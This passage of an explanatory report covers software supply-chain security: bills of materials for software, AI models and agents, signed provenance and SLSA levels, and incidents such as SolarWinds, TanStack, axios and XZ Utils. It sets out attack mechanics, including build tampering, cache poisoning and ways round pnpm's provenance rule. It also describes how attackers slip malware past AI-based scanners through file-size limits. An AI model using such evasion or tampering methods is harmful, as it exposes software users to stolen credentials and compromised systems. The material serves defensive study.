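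Information about who made a component is especially poor. None of the three tools in the 2026 comparison filled in the supplier field for any component. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licenses. CISA has replaced "supplier" with "component producer" because people disagreed about whether a distributor counted as a supplier. The new name is clearer, but it does not help tools find the information.

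In explaining its changes from 2021, CISA writes that recipients can now "expect SBOM data to be accurate". The studies support this only for package names and versions, and only when a lockfile exists and everyone agrees on the scope. A valid signature in the new signature field shows that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but the list may still be incomplete. CISA leaves accuracy and completeness outside its minimum elements and suggests that recipients use binary analysis to look for components the list omits.

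### Lists for models, data and agents

An AI application needs an AI BOM in addition to an ordinary SBOM. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*, which has 50 fields in seven groups. The fields for each model include its producer, version, license, training methods, a hash of its weights and its lineage (any earlier model it derives from). The fields for each dataset include its contents, sensitivity, license, hash and provenance (where the data came from and how it was collected, cleaned and labeled). Other groups cover data flow through the system, infrastructure, security controls and performance measures.

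Despite the title, the G7 elements are not mandatory. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that the elements therefore cannot serve as a baseline, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. It proposes a shorter starting list that includes names, versions, licenses, direct suppliers and a way to check that a file is the right one. It classes original data sources, dataset lineage, country of origin and processing history as much harder to record consistently.

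The booking company can check only some of these fields. If it downloads a model's weights, it can compute their hash and confirm that it has the listed file. A dataset's hash is weaker evidence, because it identifies the dataset but does not show that the producer trained the model on it. An outsider generally has to take the producer's word for where the data came from and what the producer filtered out. If someone else processed the data first, the producer may not know either. With a hosted model, the company has no weights to hash, so it cannot confirm which model is answering its patients.

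Friedman and Leiserson add that many of the largest commercial model makers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information is often missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have authors record the gaps. Under CISA's rules for ordinary SBOMs, authors should also distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. A buyer can then ask about specific gaps, though the entries themselves are no more reliable.

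Automation can help when one organization controls the whole process. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX with fields for a hash of the model, its training data and its runtime settings. Their software fills in such fields while a job runs and ties the record to a hash of the results. They report that 96.2% of its vulnerability matches were correct and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%. But they tested it in a simulated research environment with a fairly small model that predicts cancer outcomes, so the test does not show that the method would work for a large model that another company trained in secret.

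Agents create a further gap, because a list of components doesn't show what an agent may do with them. An SBOM might show that the booking assistant includes a calendar library, but not whether the assistant can cancel an appointment without asking anyone. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field for a system's autonomy but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may treat the subject differently.

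Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an inventory to fill this gap. It records an agent's tools, permissions, memory and credentials, the actions that need human approval, and the logs that would let investigators reconstruct an incident. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents and found that it covered every category of risk they considered relevant, whereas an SBOM covered 10.5% and an AI BOM 20.9%. The comparison favors their design, since they chose both the categories and the fields that each category requires. A more practical result is that their software correctly identified all 33 changes they made to the inventories, such as a new tool or the removal of an approval step. A reviewer could compare inventories this way before each release. This would catch only declared changes, however, because the inventory describes what an agent is supposed to be able to do,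 and the agent's real permissions may be wider.

### Dependencies as a graph

A complete list can still have thousands of entries, and no organization can examine them all equally closely. One way to decide which to prioritize is to treat the components as a directed graph, with an arrow from each component to every component it depends on. These dependencies are recorded in the SBOM's dependency field.

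Suppose a company has two applications. App1 uses components A and B, and App2 uses B. Component A uses C, and B uses C and D. A component's direct dependents are the applications and components that use it with nothing in between. Its reach is the number of all applications and components that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

| Component | Direct dependents | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (App1) | 1 (App1) |
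| B | 2 (App1, App2) | 2 (App1, App2) |
| C | 2 (A, B) | 4 (A, B, App1, App2) |
| D | 1 (B) | 3 (B, App1, App2) |

B and C have the same number of direct dependents, but a compromise of C could affect twice as many other components. D has only one direct dependent, but a compromise of it could still affect more components than a compromise of B. A company that ranked its components by direct use would put D near the bottom. Log4j was in a similar position in many products.

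Reach is an upper limit on the spread of harm. App1 may use a part of A that never calls C, or a lockfile may keep App1 on an older, safe version. The result also depends on the quality of the dependency list. For example, when Trivy attaches a transitive dependency directly to the application, the graph loses the components in between.

The same graph can be read in the other direction to count everything that one application needs. If each of n components has the same chance p of compromise in a given period, and the compromises are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

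1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 9.5%. The value of p is only illustrative, but the result shows how a tiny risk per component adds up. At the same p, the npm project with 2,249 production packages has a 20% chance of containing at least one compromised component, and its development packages raise this to 51%. Most projects are much smaller. Based on Zhou and colleagues' totals, the average project with a lockfile had about 235 dependencies in Rust, 48 in Ruby, 31 in Python and 11 in PHP.

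The assumption of independence is wrong, mainly because components share maintainers. Suppose 100 accounts control the 1,000 components, ten each, and each account has a 0.0001 chance of being taken over. The chance of at least one compromise falls to about 1%, but a single takeover compromises ten components. The average number of compromised components stays the same. So for a given p, the simple formula overstates how often an application is hit and understates how many of its components are compromised when it is. ChainDrop fit this pattern, since most of the infected packages belonged to a few publishers. Worms also break the assumption, because each compromise makes others more likely. And attackers prefer accounts that control popular packages, so p varies between accounts.

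### Reach in real registries

The best-known measurement, *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), analyzed the npm registry as it stood in 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Some popular packages reached more than 100,000 others, and 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000. A very small number of accounts together reached most of the registry. These figures are out of date, since npm has grown several times over, but the later worms are consistent with a network in which a few accounts matter far more than the rest.

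A registry also contains many abandoned packages that nobody runs, so a package's reach within it is an imperfect guide to real use. *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (Nagle, Powell and colleagues, 2024) instead used scans of production software at more than 10,000 companies. In 17% of the most widely used projects outside npm, a single developer wrote more than 80% of the year's changes, and in 40%, one or two developers did. These percentages measure how concentrated development work is, rather than a project's reach.

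A company can't learn from either kind of measurement which accounts its own software depends on. An SBOM has a field for the organization that produced a component, which tools usually fill in badly or leave empty, but no field for the people who can publish new versions. To find out whether one person controls two of its critical components, a company would have to combine its SBOMs with account records from the registries.

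### Scoring criticality

A criticality score ranks projects by how much others would suffer if they failed. The best-known one comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It combines ten signals about a project, including its age, its number of contributors, how often they change the code and how many other projects depend on it. Each signal receives a value between 0 and 1:

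log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))

Here S is the measured number and T is the threshold at which the signal reaches its full value. The score is the weighted average of the signal values. The numbers of contributors and dependents get double weight, and a longer time since the last update lowers the score. Because of the logarithm, a signal's value rises fastest when S is small. The threshold for dependents is 500,000, but a project with 1,000 dependents already receives 0.53 of the full value.

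The original version estimated the number of dependents from how often a project's name appeared in commit messages on GitHub, not from a dependency graph. This works for languages without a central registry, but it can miss a component that many projects use indirectly and never mention. Several of the other signals measure activity, so a small, finished library with one maintainer may score low even if thousands of applications depend on it.

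Such a score is better suited to a foundation deciding which projects to fund than to a hospital. A hospital would do better to start with the graph of its own software and then consider which components can read the patient database.

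## Signatures and build records that show where software came from

An accurate SBOM shows the hospital which version of a product it runs, but not whether someone tampered with that version before it arrived. The best-known case of this is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. In 2020, Orion customers installed updates that carried SolarWinds' valid signature but contained a back door.

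SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers did not alter the company's source code repository. They had been in its systems for at least nine months when they tested their method in October 2019. They later inserted the back door while SolarWinds' own servers were building the Orion versions released between March and June 2020. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the attackers' program watched for the start of compilation, the step that turns source code into a runnable program, and swapped one source file for a malicious version. It included safeguards against failed builds, which might have alerted the developers. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* notes that the valid signature suggests the attackers inserted their code before the signing step.

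Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact the attackers. The attackers ignored most of the rest. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, and its estimate rests on a sample of internet address lookups. However, FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021) also describes a much smaller group of further victims among about 18,000 affected customers, and attributes the campaign to spies who were probably Russian. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that nine federal agencies were compromised. The software's signature did nothing to limit the damage, which stayed down because of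 the attackers' choice of targets.

### From hashes to build records

The simplest check is to compute the hash of a downloaded file and compare it with the expected hash. A match shows that the file is the expected one. A lockfile automates this comparison. The check doesn't protect the user if an attacker can also change the expected hash, or if the file was already malicious when someone recorded its hash.

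A publisher signs a file by combining its hash with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. SolarWinds itself signed the compromised update its customers received, so the signature was valid but did not protect them.

Publishers often lose or leak private keys, and users often don't know which public key to trust. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the process. A publisher, or its build pipeline, logs in with an existing identity such as a GitHub account. Sigstore's Fulcio component issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The publisher signs the file, and Rekor, a public log, records the signature. The user then checks the certificate and the log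 entry instead of keeping a list of trusted keys. The log also lets a project's owners check for signatures others made in their name. The log does not record which registry delivered the file, so a copy uploaded to a second registry has the same signature.

In-toto, a framework for recording how people make software, lets a publisher sign statements about a file as well as the file itself. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that in-toto began with signed records of each production step, which let a user check that the expected steps had produced the file. It later adopted a standard form of statement called an attestation. An attestation has a subject (the files it is about, with their hashes), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim). A claim might be that a file passed a security scan or, in a provenance attestation, that a certain pipeline built it from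 a certain source.

SLSA supplies a standard format for provenance and grades how far a user can rely on it. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

- Level 1: The build process produces provenance, which may be unsigned. This helps to catch honest mistakes, but an attacker can easily forge it.
- Level 2: A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance. This protects against tampering after the build.
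- Level 3: The platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secret away from the steps that users define. This protects against tampering during the build.

Level 2 would not have been enough at SolarWinds, where the tampering happened during the build.

### Checking one package

Suppose the booking company installs undici, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. The company's tool downloads the package and its provenance attestation. It checks the signature with the key in the certificate, confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate, and checks in the log that the attestation was signed before the certificate expired. It can then compare each field with what the company expects.

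| Field | What it contains | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate identity | Repository nodejs/undici, workflow file release.yml, branch main | Is this the project's usual release pipeline? |
| Subject | The package's name, version and hash | Does the hash match the downloaded file? |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Can the tool interpret this kind of claim? |
| Build type | The kind of build, such as a GitHub Actions workflow | Does the tool know what the parameters mean for this kind? |
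| External parameters | Inputs that someone outside the platform can set, such as the repository and branch | Are they the expected ones? |
| Internal parameters | Inputs that the platform sets | Usually nothing, but they help in an investigation |
| Resolved dependencies | Files the build fetched, including the exact commit (saved version) of the source | Does this commit exist in the project's repository? |
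| Builder | The platform that ran the build, here a machine hosted by GitHub | Does the company trust this platform? |
| Invocation | The particular run of the pipeline | Did the run succeed? |

The builder field matters most, because the platform fills in the others. *package v1*, the documentation for a programming library for this format, says the accuracy and completeness of the build description depend on the builder. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* also warns against treating the format as evidence in itself.

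The company also needs to know what provenance to expect for each package. If it accepts any valid attestation, an attacker can build a malicious package from their own repository and attach truthful provenance naming that repository. The usual solution is to compare each release with earlier ones, but requiring an exact match causes many alarms. *A Difference Without a Distinction* found that requiring the full certificate identity to stay the same would raise an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the identity includes the branch or release label. Ignoring that part reduced the share to 13.9%. The company would do better to require the same repository and workflow file for every release and allow the release label to change.

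### Valid attestations on TanStack's malicious releases

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published malicious releases of TanStack libraries that would have passed almost every check in the table. TanStack maintains JavaScript libraries for web applications, one of which has over 12 million weekly downloads. TanStack published its releases through a GitHub pipeline with trusted publishing, so there was no stored npm token to steal.

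According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker copied a TanStack repository on May 10 and gave the copy an unrelated name so that it would not show up in searches for copies. The next morning the attacker proposed a change to the original repository. One of TanStack's automated workflows tested such proposals, even from strangers, without waiting for approval. The workflow's author had tried to limit what this test could do, but it could still write to the cache that the release pipeline also used. By 11:29 UTC the attacker's code had placed poisoned files in that cache. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, which left nothing suspicious to review.

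The poisoned files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline, and another accepted change started a second run a minute later. Both runs loaded the poisoned cache. The attacker's code then took the short-lived publishing token from the running pipeline's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, in one batch at 19:20 and another at 19:26. Together the batches contained 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each.

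The malware stole cloud, GitHub and npm credentials from the machines that installed it, and tried to spread to other packages. The attack was part of the largest wave of the worm that TeamPCP spread in April and May. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

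An outside researcher reported the malicious packages at about 19:50. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. It had to ask npm to remove most of the versions, because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests. Both pipeline runs failed and skipped the normal publishing step, but 84 new versions appeared anyway. This made the attack easier to notice, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer.

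The malicious packages carried valid provenance that named the right repository, workflow and branch. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes reports that this was Level 3 provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and it prevents code inside the build from accessing the signing identity. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack. The project is defending its own framework, but its argument is sound here because the attack depended on the shared cache. SLSA also concedes that the risky workflow setting is outside its scope, and that attackers can use the same setting to steal credentials without tampering with a build.

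SLSA points out that checking the outcome of each run would have revealed the problem, but that standard tools for verifying provenance do not do this. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack has since removed the risky setting, switched off the caches and planned stricter control over changes to workflows.

### Does signing give false comfort?

A valid provenance attestation proves that the named platform produced this exact file during a run of the named pipeline, provided that the platform and the signing service are trustworthy. It cannot show that anyone authorized the source change. In ChainDrop, the attestations on the first infected packages correctly named a commit that the attacker had made. An attestation also cannot show that the build environment was clean, as TanStack's customers discovered, or that the code is harmless. SLSA's levels do not cover code quality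 or malicious producers. A package's level also does not apply to its dependencies, which are assessed separately.

*TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, argues that provenance can give defenders false comfort, because the signal they rely on worked perfectly and still made the malicious packages look trustworthy. It calls the attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. A similar attack occurred on PyPI in 2024, when two malicious releases from Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, came through the project's own workflow.

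The best evidence against CybelAngel's argument is the compromise of axios, another JavaScript library for web requests, on March 31, 2026. The attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and used it to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which added a malicious dependency that gave outsiders remote control of the machine installing it. Datadog Security Labs reports that axios has over 100 million weekly downloads and that the malicious releases were available for about three hours. The genuine version 1.14.0 had gone out through trusted publishing, but the attacker published directly from the account, so neither malicious release had provenance. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noticed that the malicious versions also had no matching release on GitHub, and suggests this as a general warning sign.

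A tool that required provenance could have refused version 1.14.1 immediately. According to VentureBeat (2026), the first infections came after 89 seconds, whereas Socket's scanner took six minutes to flag the malware. But npm had no rule to reject a release that lacked provenance when earlier releases had it. Trusted publishing also did not disable the project's older, long-lived token, so the less secure way to publish still worked.

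pnpm has had an optional rule of this kind since November 2025. It refuses a release whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* replayed the rule on the 41 malicious releases from its 12 reconstructed attacks. The rule flagged 17 releases, including both from axios, and every release it missed belonged to a package with no earlier evidence to compare. In a wider census of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had such evidence before the attack. That share is uncertain, because a few large campaigns contribute many of the packages.

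Attackers could also have used the access they had to get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past pnpm's rule. For 13 of these, they would have needed only provenance from a repository they controlled, because the rule does not check which repository the provenance names. For the other two, the axios releases, the attacker would have had to replace the project's trusted publisher, because pnpm ranks trusted publishing above provenance. Control of the npm account made this possible. Checking the repository would make such evasion harder, but neither that check nor pnpm's rule catches an attacker who controls the real pipeline. The same census found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule would have flagged none of them.

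The criticism that attestations give false comfort is therefore fair when users treat a valid one as proof of safety, but it is a poor reason to abandon them. If a project always uses attestations and users check for them, an attacker who has stolen only a publishing token can no longer pass off a release as normal, and has to break into the pipeline or the source repository instead. ChainDrop and TanStack show that attackers can do this.

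### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

Most packages have no attestations or similar records. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked at the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI, crates.io (the registry for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), and found such records for only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* examined npm packages that release new versions regularly and found higher rates, with signed provenance for 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample. Since a small number of packages account for most downloads, attestations probably cover a much larger share of downloads than of packages.

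It is less clear how many users check attestations. The closest measure is a search that found 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, with pnpm's optional rule switched on. More than a third of these repositories exempt some releases from the rule. The real number of users who check is higher, because the search doesn't cover companies' private repositories or other ways of checking. They are probably still a small minority, because users have to switch the rule on themselves.

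The exemptions exist because maintainers sometimes publish genuine releases by hand. With the rule on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, or 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, version 6.3.1 of semver, a small tool for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures. It contained a security fix, and a maintainer had published it without provenance in 2023. A strict rule can therefore block the fix for a known flaw. The same problem affected uuid, a package that generates identifiers, in April 2026. Its maintainers released one fix for three older versions on the same day, two through the pipeline and one by hand, and pnpm blocked the one published by hand. They re-released it through the pipeline five days later.

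Checking a whole dependency tree also takes a lot of work. SLSA addresses this with a verification summary, in which a trusted party checks many attestations and signs a single verdict. A small company could then check one signature per component, but it would depend on another party's judgment.

### Rebuilding software from its source

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Someone who doubts a published package can then rebuild it from the source and check whether the two files match. SolarWinds adopted a version of this after the attack. It now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way.

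An outsider who tries this must first find out which source, tools and instructions the publisher used. Solarin and colleagues call a build verifiable if an independent party can recover that information and produce an equivalent file. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically, using only what was publicly available through the registries. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical or differed only in details that do not affect what the program does, such as timestamps or documentation.

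Among npm packages without provenance records, about half of the rebuilds ran to completion, and 52.9% of those matched the published package, so only about 27% of the packages tested passed. The same calculation gives about 32% for PyPI, 56% for RubyGems and 65% for crates.io, whose packages usually include a record of their source commit. These figures overstate the pass rate for all packages without provenance records, because the study left out those with no link to a public repository. Better tools would raise the figures somewhat. In a separate test on 600 packages, the study's software verified 55%, compared with 26% for OSS Rebuild, Google's rebuilding service.

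Most mismatches had innocent causes. For example, the publisher had used a slightly different version of a build tool, or the pipeline had generated files or changed the source before packaging it. Sometimes the provenance recorded the commit that started the pipeline, but the pipeline had then made another commit and built the package from that one.

Packages with provenance passed verification more often, but mainly because careful projects are more likely to adopt provenance. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without it, using provenance raised the share that passed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Provenance helps a verifier find the source, but it usually omits the exact tool versions.

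Harmless mismatches are so common that no registry could reject every package that fails to match. A mismatch would be more suspicious in a package whose earlier releases had always matched. Rebuilding in a clean environment should have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds and TanStack, because the malicious code was not in the source that the builds were supposed to use. It would not have exposed ChainDrop's first packages, because the attacker had added the malicious files to the repository and a faithful rebuild would have included them.

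### What isolated builds and source review would add

GitHub lets projects reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared workflow instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. One well-guarded workflow is easier to defend than thousands of separate ones, but compromising it would affect every project that uses it. Isolation between projects also gives little protection if the attacker controls the platform itself, as at SolarWinds. SLSA claims only that its higher levels make such an attack harder. A draft SLSA track for the build environment is meant to detect tampering with the platform's core components.

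Isolated builds do not help when the source is already malicious. SLSA version 1.2 therefore added a source track, which records how each change entered a repository. Level 2 requires a reliable history and signed evidence of how each source version was created. At Level 3, the repository platform also continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass tests. At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to protected branches.

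Two-person review might have stopped the first ChainDrop releases, because the attacker controlled one developer's account and would have needed a second person's approval. An account with enough rights can turn off the review requirement, so users would also have to check the source attestations and reject any release that lacked the usual review. Two-person review would have helped TanStack less, because the project's automated test ran the malicious change without anyone having to review or accept it.

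Source review also misses uploads that bypass the repository, as happened with axios. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about JavaScript, proposes requiring a second maintainer to approve each release of the most downloaded packages with a signed attestation, and argues that this would have kept the malicious axios versions off npm. The proposal suits projects with several active maintainers, but keyv, where ChainDrop began, had only one.

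## Vetting components and deciding when to update

A second maintainer who approves every release is a safeguard only if that person is honest. XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools on most Linux systems, had one maintainer from 2009. In October 2021 a newcomer began sending in improvements. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstruct what happened next from code changes, emails and GitHub records. The newcomer contributed code through 2022 and gained permission to change the repository that year, while other accounts, probably fake, pressured the project on its mailing list. In 2023 the newcomer took over much of the routine work, such as translations, automated tests and the build system. In early 2024 the newcomer released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a back door in them.

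The attacker targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd uses a library from XZ. Through this transitive dependency, anyone with the attacker's private key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in.

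Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the back door by chance. Logins on a test system were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024) explained the back door in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the bad releases had spread mainly to pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

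### Which checks would have caught it

Defenders had several chances to stop the attack. Within weeks, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) were matching defenses to its stages in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*. Most of the malicious code sat in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, which are normal in a compression project. The instruction that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that distributions download. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instruction. But Przymus and Durieux note that archives normally differ from the repository, because tools add files while preparing them, so someone would have had to examine the differences closely. A distribution that built XZ straight from the repository would have received the hidden code without the instruction to run it. The attacker could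 have put the instruction in the repository too, but anyone could then have seen it.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) tests a stricter rule. Its tool, Foreman, limits which files each build step may read. Compiling a program shouldn't normally require its test files, so the researchers barred that step from reading them. When they built the compromised XZ, Foreman flagged exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. The rule is sensible for many projects, but the researchers already knew where the code was hidden when they chose it.

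Comparing the finished library with an older version might also have worked. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), AI models summarized the differences between versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 and judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the new version as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged it harmless when it used its own summaries but malicious when it used GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because its training data could have included accounts of the attack.

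Running XZ in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, would probably not have revealed the back door. Freund found that the build inserted it only when someone was packaging XZ for certain kinds of Linux. The back door stayed inactive unless the OpenSSH server loaded it, and it appeared to detect some debugging tools.

### Project scores

The checks above require work on each release. A project health score takes less work because it rates the project's habits instead. The best-known is OpenSSF Scorecard, from the foundation behind the criticality score. It runs automated checks on a public repository, scores each from 0 to 10, and combines the scores into a weighted average. It checks, for example, whether someone reviews changes before the project accepts them, whether the project is active, and whether its workflows run strangers' code with dangerous permissions.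 The TanStack attacker got in through a workflow of this last kind.

Scorecard would have been less useful for XZ. The attacker moved the project to GitHub and worked on its automated tests, which looked like improvements, so the score might have risen as the attacker gained control. A careful maintainer who works alone, however, gets a low mark for code review. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a component is malicious, but it can help the booking company choose between two similar libraries or decide which to examine first.

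### Scanning for malware

The simplest malware scanners look for suspicious patterns in a package's code, such as a new installation script or a long encoded string. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on research by the data company Databricks, which examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Attackers had added or changed an installation script in 78% of compromised versions of legitimate packages, but in only 4% of the packages they had created themselves. A rule that flags these changes would therefore catch most of the first group and almost none of the second. The sample includes only packages that Databricks' scanner had flagged and another source had confirmed, so it can't show how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

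Attackers can also avoid installation scripts, as the makers of sckit did. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes another package that avoided them and had millions of recorded downloads. A sandbox can reveal malware even when its code is disguised, because the malware eventually has to open files or contact a server. But the sandbox records only what happens during the test, so the tester has to use the package as a real program would, not just install it.

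Large language models can read code and judge what it is for, which fixed rules can't do. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. An F1 score falls when a model misses malicious packages or flags safe ones, and is 1 only if it does neither. Most models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones too. If the weakest model had caught every malicious package, its score of 0.40 would mean three false alarms for each correct warning.

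These results are rough because the test used only ten malicious and 93 safe files, all from small packages. Most of the models were also small or old by 2026, and stronger ones should do better. The models were worse at identifying which specific malicious behaviors a package contained, scoring only 0.48 in a larger test. Ryan and colleagues recommend using the models to select packages for human review.

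*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much harder material. The researchers work at Socket, which sells a malware scanner. They ran the largest tenth of a collection of npm package files through two kinds of scanner with three models. The scanners missed 28% to 40% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the safe ones. File size accounted for many of the misses. Between 14% and 31% of the files were too long for the scanner to analyze, and the study counted these as passed, as a registry would in practice. Attackers can exploit this limit. In June 2026 they hid malware in a list of 1.3 million numbers in a compromised version of ai-sdk-ollama, a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads.

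CASHEWS, the researchers' own tool, decodes disguised code, shortens long strings and selects the parts most likely to matter before a model reads the file. With it, the scanners could analyze nearly every file and missed 16% to 22% of the malicious ones, while false alarms rose to at most 2.9%. An attacker who knows how the tool works may still be able to keep malicious code out of what the model reads.

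Because malicious packages are rare, even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate can give about as many false warnings as correct ones. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 safe packages for each malicious one, so a batch of 7,400 packages would include 100 malicious ones. A scanner that misses 30% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would give 70 correct warnings and 73 false ones. Among new releases of established packages, the malicious share is far smaller, and false warnings would greatly outnumber correct ones. A registry would therefore delay many honest maintainers if it blocked every flagged release, and would need many reviewers to check them all by hand.

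### How many malicious packages there are

Published counts of malicious packages differ enormously. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* reports that the company had counted more than 1.8 million over about a decade, up to the end of June 2026. npm accounted for 96.6% of those from the second quarter. Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* counts just over 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. Databricks' total of 5,400 over 11 months is close to GitHub's. Sonatype includes mass-published junk packages and merely unwanted programs, which probably explains much of the difference.

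The number of packages is also a poor guide to danger. Compromised versions of legitimate packages made up only 7% of Databricks' sample, or roughly 380 packages, but more than 99% of the downloads. Those figures include downloads of clean versions, but the contrast is still large. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. At their average rate, the poisoned versions of LiteLLM passed 40,000 downloads in less than an hour.

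Users can avoid most attacker-created packages by checking new dependencies before adopting them. A compromised package, however, is usually one the user adopted long ago for good reasons, and the danger comes with its next update.

### LiteLLM and the newest version

Many users install updates almost immediately. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. LiteLLM shows how this exposes them. Its two malicious versions drew their 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI puts the normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute, so:

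152 minutes × 1,700 installs a minute ≈ 258,000 installs

119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 46%

Nearly half of all installs therefore took whatever version was newest. PyPI puts the share at 40% to 50%. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the normal rate is an average over whole weeks and the attack came on a Tuesday, which was probably busier than average.

A lockfile made before the attack would have kept a project on its earlier version of LiteLLM, but someone who updated the lockfile during those two and a half hours would have recorded the malicious version. A lockfile also doesn't protect installs that bypass it, as in Backstage's tests during ChainDrop. And every project has to update its lockfile eventually, so its maintainers still have to decide when a new version is safe to accept.

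With a three-day cooldown, a tool refuses any version released less than three days ago. This would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions even without a lockfile, since three days is about 28 times as long as they were available. It would also have blocked the malicious Telnyx versions, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI recommends a cooldown that covers everything a developer's machine installs, together with a lockfile for each application.

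The main package tools for JavaScript and Python now offer cooldowns, but users generally have to switch them on. Dependabot, GitHub's service that proposes dependency updates, is an exception. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July that the service would wait three days before proposing a new release. This delays only Dependabot's proposals, so a developer who installs the newest version by hand still gets it at once.

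### When waiting is dangerous

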